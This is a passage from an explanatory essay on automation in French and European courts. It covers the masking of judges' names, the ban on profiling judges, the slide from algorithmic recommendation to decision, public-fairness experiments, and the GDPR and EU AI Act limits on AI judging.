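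Under the present rules, a judge or clerk can have their name masked only if publication would threaten their safety or privacy, or that of people close to them. The president of the court decides. Anyone concerned can then apply to a designated judge at the Cour de cassation, and appeal from there to the court's first president. Ludet's working group thought this put too much of the burden on the individual, who has to know that a decision is about to be published, foresee the danger and justify the request. The rules do not specify whether a request suspends publication.

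Almost everyone in the group wanted to mask the names automatically, largely in response to insults and threats on social media, which the ban on profiling does not prevent. The national bar council opposed masking judges' names, but said that if they were masked, lawyers' names should be too. The group's draft kept the ban on profiling, presumably because companies with access to the fuller versions would still see who had decided each case.

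Article 10 of a 2026 bill on criminal justice would have made the masking of judges' and clerks' names automatic. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale deleted it after objections from very different political camps. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, for the left-wing GDR group, argued that wealthy companies could reconstruct the masked information while citizens and independent researchers lost access. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, added that masking could weaken the rights of the defence. Deputies from the far-right Rassemblement National objected in their own amendment that anonymous judges were incompatible with justice given in the name of the French people.

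These were arguments for keeping the names public, and none of the three amendments would have repealed the ban on profiling. But the point about unequal access also applies to the ban. If a company can quietly build its own database of judges, banning reuse of the public one mainly restrains those who cannot afford to build their own.

The Senate had supported Article 10, but the joint committee of the two chambers left it out of the final bill. Anne Bergantz, who presented the committee's text on 8 July, regretted the omission and called anonymity an indispensable protection against profiling and automated evaluation, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026). LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 23 July. Without Article 10, published judgments still name judges by default, and the 2019 ban remains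 the main legal obstacle to profiling them.

It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever brought a case under the ban. A company that openly sells judge rankings would be easy to find, and the threat of prison probably deters most French legaltech businesses. A law firm that asks an AI system to profile a judge for internal use would be much harder to detect, because the only visible sign might be a better-prepared argument in court.

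## How much of a judicial decision a machine may take over

Profiling a judge is useful only when a judge decides the case, but courts can also hand parts of the decision to software, from finding the relevant documents to issuing the judgment.

| What the machine does | Who decides | What a litigant can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and sorts documents or past judgments | The judge | The judgment, but rarely the search behind it |
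| Recommends an outcome, such as release or a sum of money | The judge, who may depart from the recommendation | The judge's reasons, and the recommendation if the court discloses it |
| Drafts the judgment | The judge who signs it | The judgment, though it is hard to prove that the judge did not examine the case |
| Issues the decision | No judge, although people chose the rules or the training data | The result, if the law allows recourse to a human judge |

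### From search to signature

Search software is the least controversial. In 2018 G'sell described programs that pick out the relevant documents from those the parties exchange before an English or American trial. A US federal court accepted the method in 2012 and the English High Court in 2016. She saw no sign of it in France, where the parties exchange far fewer documents, and regarded it as only a small step towards automation. But a search can still affect the outcome, because a judge cannot weigh a document or precedent that the program did not find. The losing party does not see the list of search results behind the judgment.

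A recommendation goes further by proposing an answer, and a draft goes further still by also supplying the reasons. G'sell asked whether the courts might one day want software to write decisions in the simplest and most repetitive cases, so that judges would only have to endorse them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2021) that China had already introduced systems that help judges by formulating judgments from past decisions.

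Written reasons are normally a litigant's best evidence of how the judge thought. If software wrote them, they show only that the judge found them acceptable or was too busy to object. For example, a judge who had to approve 200 drafts in a 35-hour week would have about ten minutes for each, including any time spent on the file. An appeal court reading a well-written judgment may be unable to tell how the judge used those ten minutes.

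No country seems to let AI decide whole contested cases. *Robot Judges?*, a student review of the field, found no jurisdiction that had handed entire cases to AI. Chen and colleagues reported that Estonia was building a robot to decide claims below €7,000, but the Estonian justice ministry denied in 2022 having any such project.

In an older and simpler form of automation, German courts issue payment orders by computer without examining whether the debt exists. A debtor who objects can have the dispute heard in ordinary proceedings. This works because the order is provisional and most of the cases are uncontested. This procedure is a poor model for disputes about what happened.

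### The slide from recommendation to decision

G'sell accepted that an algorithm is only a decision-support tool as long as a human judge remains free to reject its advice. But she thought that only a single step separated an algorithm's recommendation from its decision. In the French text, courts take this step "presque insensiblement" (almost imperceptibly) when the algorithm's effectiveness is hard to dispute.

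The phrase "dès lors que" can mean either "once" or "since". The English translation uses "since", which turns a condition into a claim that algorithms are already effective. The conditional reading is easier to defend, and it fits better with G'sell's mention, a few lines later, of research that cast doubt on the accuracy of COMPAS. But she also cited the American bail simulation as a sign of what such tools could do, so she seems to have thought some already came close to meeting that condition.

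Judges have an incentive to follow the software's advice. A judge who releases a defendant against that advice will probably get the blame if the defendant commits another offence, while a judge who followed it can point to the software. The recommendation can therefore become the decision in practice without any change in the law.

American courts so far show little sign of this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores or use them as a shortcut. Judges in the field trial of the PSA followed most of its recommendations, but they would presumably have made many of the same decisions without it. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

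Some judges also have good reasons to disagree with the software. A study of 62 American judges found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They seemed to make good use of facts the tool lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a very good predictor of misconduct. If a court forced every judge to follow the tool, it would prevent such mistakes but lose the skill of the judges who do better than the tool.

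This evidence is a weak test of the conditional version of G'sell's argument, because the effectiveness of these tools is quite easy to dispute. A better test would use a much more accurate tool or a court where judges are short of time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, according to research on "automation bias" (the tendency to trust automated advice too much), workload affects how people respond to such advice.

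### What changed in "AI Judges"

G'sell (2021) returned to the question in *AI Judges*, her chapter for the Cambridge handbook. The chapter is behind a paywall, but its public abstract and the publisher's summary give its main position. In the abstract, she called the full automation of judicial decisions a "very unlikely eventuality". She set aside the robot judge from a sketch on the American satirical programme *The Daily Show* and asked how far increasingly sophisticated machines could help courts.

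According to the publisher's summary of *AI Judges* (2022), technology will lead to a "progressive and subtle redistribution of tasks" and will probably not remove humans from judging. The summary also says that disputes will be resolved faster and more cheaply, and that data analysis will be used to evaluate the work of the courts and the quality of justice. France's 2019 ban would allow such an evaluation of a court but not of a named judge.

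G'sell's 2018 article was darker in tone. She began it by suggesting that the judge of this century might one day have nothing human left, and according to its English abstract, the judge's work "will gradually be automated". But she also wrote that automation in France was still embryonic, so she was not predicting robot judges within a few years.

Both texts describe a gradual change that people may hardly notice. They differ mainly in emphasis, with the article focusing on judges losing control of their decisions and the chapter's summary on what courts and litigants could gain. They also differ slightly in substance, since the article left open whether machines would eventually replace judges, while the chapter treats this as very unlikely.

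The earlier worry remains despite the later forecast, because tasks can move to the machine "subtly" until the judge has little left to decide. If a judge signed every draft without reading the file, there would still be a human in the courtroom, and a statistician would count the case as decided by a human.

### Weizenbaum, Volokh and public opinion

The abstract of "AI Judges" attributes the opposing view to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created Eliza, one of the first conversational programs. In 1976 he argued that important decisions should not be left to machines, because they lack compassion and wisdom. Even if a computer reached correct decisions in court, he objected, it would do so on a basis that no human should accept.

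In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed evaluating a program by the opinions it writes. He thought society should in principle accept a program as a judge if it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, decided by a panel of humans, and its makers could protect it against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reported on a Stanford lecture in which Volokh said it would be hard to justify preferring judges who had produced worse work.

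The disagreement is about the purpose of a judgment. Volokh's test measures most of what matters if the purpose is to settle a dispute correctly and explain the result convincingly. But if a litigant is also entitled to have another person take responsibility for the decision, a competition cannot settle whether a machine may take it over.

Another weakness of Volokh's test is that a panel that reads only the opinions would not notice if a persuasive one left out an inconvenient fact. The panel would need the whole file, and at a trial someone would also have to decide which witnesses to believe. Current language models write persuasively enough to make this a practical problem.

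G'sell called for a nuanced approach, which places her between Weizenbaum, who ruled the machine out on principle, and Volokh, who set a standard at which he would let it in. "Very unlikely" is a forecast, and it doesn't settle whether a court should use a good machine judge if one became available. She is closer to Weizenbaum in her 2018 doubts about the right to a fair trial, and closer to Volokh in her interest in what courts could gain from AI.

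Public opinion matters here because people are more likely to obey courts they consider fair. Chen and colleagues studied these views of fairness in two experiments with Americans. The first, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. Each read about a man called John who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could retrace the decision through a flowchart. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

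The second experiment, in March 2021, repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, and the table shows how each change affected the average rating.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Anyone can retrace the decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

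In the second experiment, participants considered an algorithm that offered a hearing and a traceable decision roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They considered a human judge who offered both fairer than either. The gap between the human judge and the algorithm was about the same for a prison sentence as for a camera refund, even though much more is at stake when someone could go to prison.

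The researchers estimated that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness 27%. The feeling that John had no voice explained only 2%. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that some people would accept machine judges if they believed the machines were accurate. But the participants were judging a stranger's case in a questionnaire, and might feel differently about their own.

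A follow-up by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), is more relevant to G'sell's worry. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, it added a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that people rated joint human–AI decisions much like human ones.

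The researchers warn of "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If the slide that G'sell described happened, many people would apparently see nothing wrong as long as a judge's name was on the decision, so courts can't rely on public complaints to reveal that judges have stopped checking.

### French and European limits

France has restricted automated justice since its data protection law of 1978. What is now Article 47 of that law forbids courts from basing a decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule applies even if a judge makes the final decision. A French judge could not base a sentence on a COMPAS-style score, but it is less clear whether the judge could look at one and then give other reasons. The rule doesn't cover a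 forecast of damages for a late delivery, because the forecast doesn't evaluate anyone's personality.

In 2018, G'sell knew of no French judgment based on behavioural profiling and wondered how long that would last. The 1978 rule, which her article does not mention, is probably part of the explanation. The abstract of "AI Judges" describes risk assessment tools as highly regulated in Europe, "particularly in France".

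The 2019 law that banned the profiling of judges also regulates online mediation, conciliation and arbitration. Providers may not base these services solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data, and those that use such processing at all must tell the parties, obtain their express consent and explain on request how it worked in their case. On paper, a party to an online mediation has a clearer right to an explanation than a litigant whose judge privately consults a forecasting tool.

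Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A country could therefore try to authorise automated judgments in some civil disputes. France has made an exception for certain administrative decisions but not for judgments. A separate EU directive covers criminal cases.

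The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, since a judge's signature might be enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. This is close to G'sell's point that a recommendation can become the decision even when someone else formally makes it. It is unclear whether the court would apply the same reasoning to a recommendation that judges nearly always follow.

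G'sell (2025) later argued, in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, that the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or impossible to apply to generative AI. She did not discuss Article 22 or the use of AI by courts, so the paper does not show whether she has changed her mind about AI judges or would extend her criticism to Article 22.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments. According to the Act's recitals, AI may support judges but should not replace them. Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU AI Act and GDPR*, note that the Act also applies to automated decision-making if the software meets the Act's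 definition of an AI system.

Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Under the Act, these duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the start date for systems used in courts now appears to be 2 December 2027.

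These duties depend on someone in the court having the time and skill to supervise the software. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that this task is too big for the judges who use the software to manage alone. A judge can notice that one recommendation looks odd, but will rarely see enough cases to discover that a system is consistently too harsh on one group.

### Generative AI reaches the courts

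In 2018 G'sell asked what would happen when software could combine past decisions with the meaning, spirit and aims of the legal rule. Language models come closer to this than the forecasting tools she knew. Given a statute, the parties' arguments and earlier judgments, they can write a reasoned draft, whether or not they understand the rule's purpose as a judge would.

The Cour de cassation (2025) set up an internal working group in May 2024 to identify possible uses of AI and consider how they would affect the role of the judge and human rights. The group published its report in April 2025. According to *IA et justice* (2025), a government summary on Vie publique, the report's main conclusion was that AI is an opportunity to improve both efficiency and quality during an unprecedented shortage of resources. AI could do in seconds work that takes people a long time and to which they add little.

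This supports G'sell's forecast that tasks would gradually move from people to machines. It is less clear what courts will do with the time they save. The change will have worked as its supporters hope if judges spend that time on difficult cases, but if courts give each judge more cases instead, judges will be under as much pressure as before to approve drafts unread.

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, the CEPEJ, keeps a catalogue of court technology tools, most of them European. The catalogue had reached 176 entries in the commission's report on 2025, including 51 added that year. The report highlights language models that help legal professionals with research. An earlier CEPEJ report concludes under the heading "Il n'existe pas de justice robot" (there is no robot justice), which fits the view in "AI Judges" that full automation is very unlikely. But a catalogue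 does not show how often judges use a tool or overrule it.

In December 2025 the commission adopted separate guidelines for courts on generative AI, CEPEJ's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025). These guidelines do not bind national courts, and they are better evidence that courts expect to use generative AI than that judges have begun to defer to it. A court could check for deference by recording how often judges change AI-written drafts, and by asking other judges to decide a sample of the unchanged cases without seeing the drafts.
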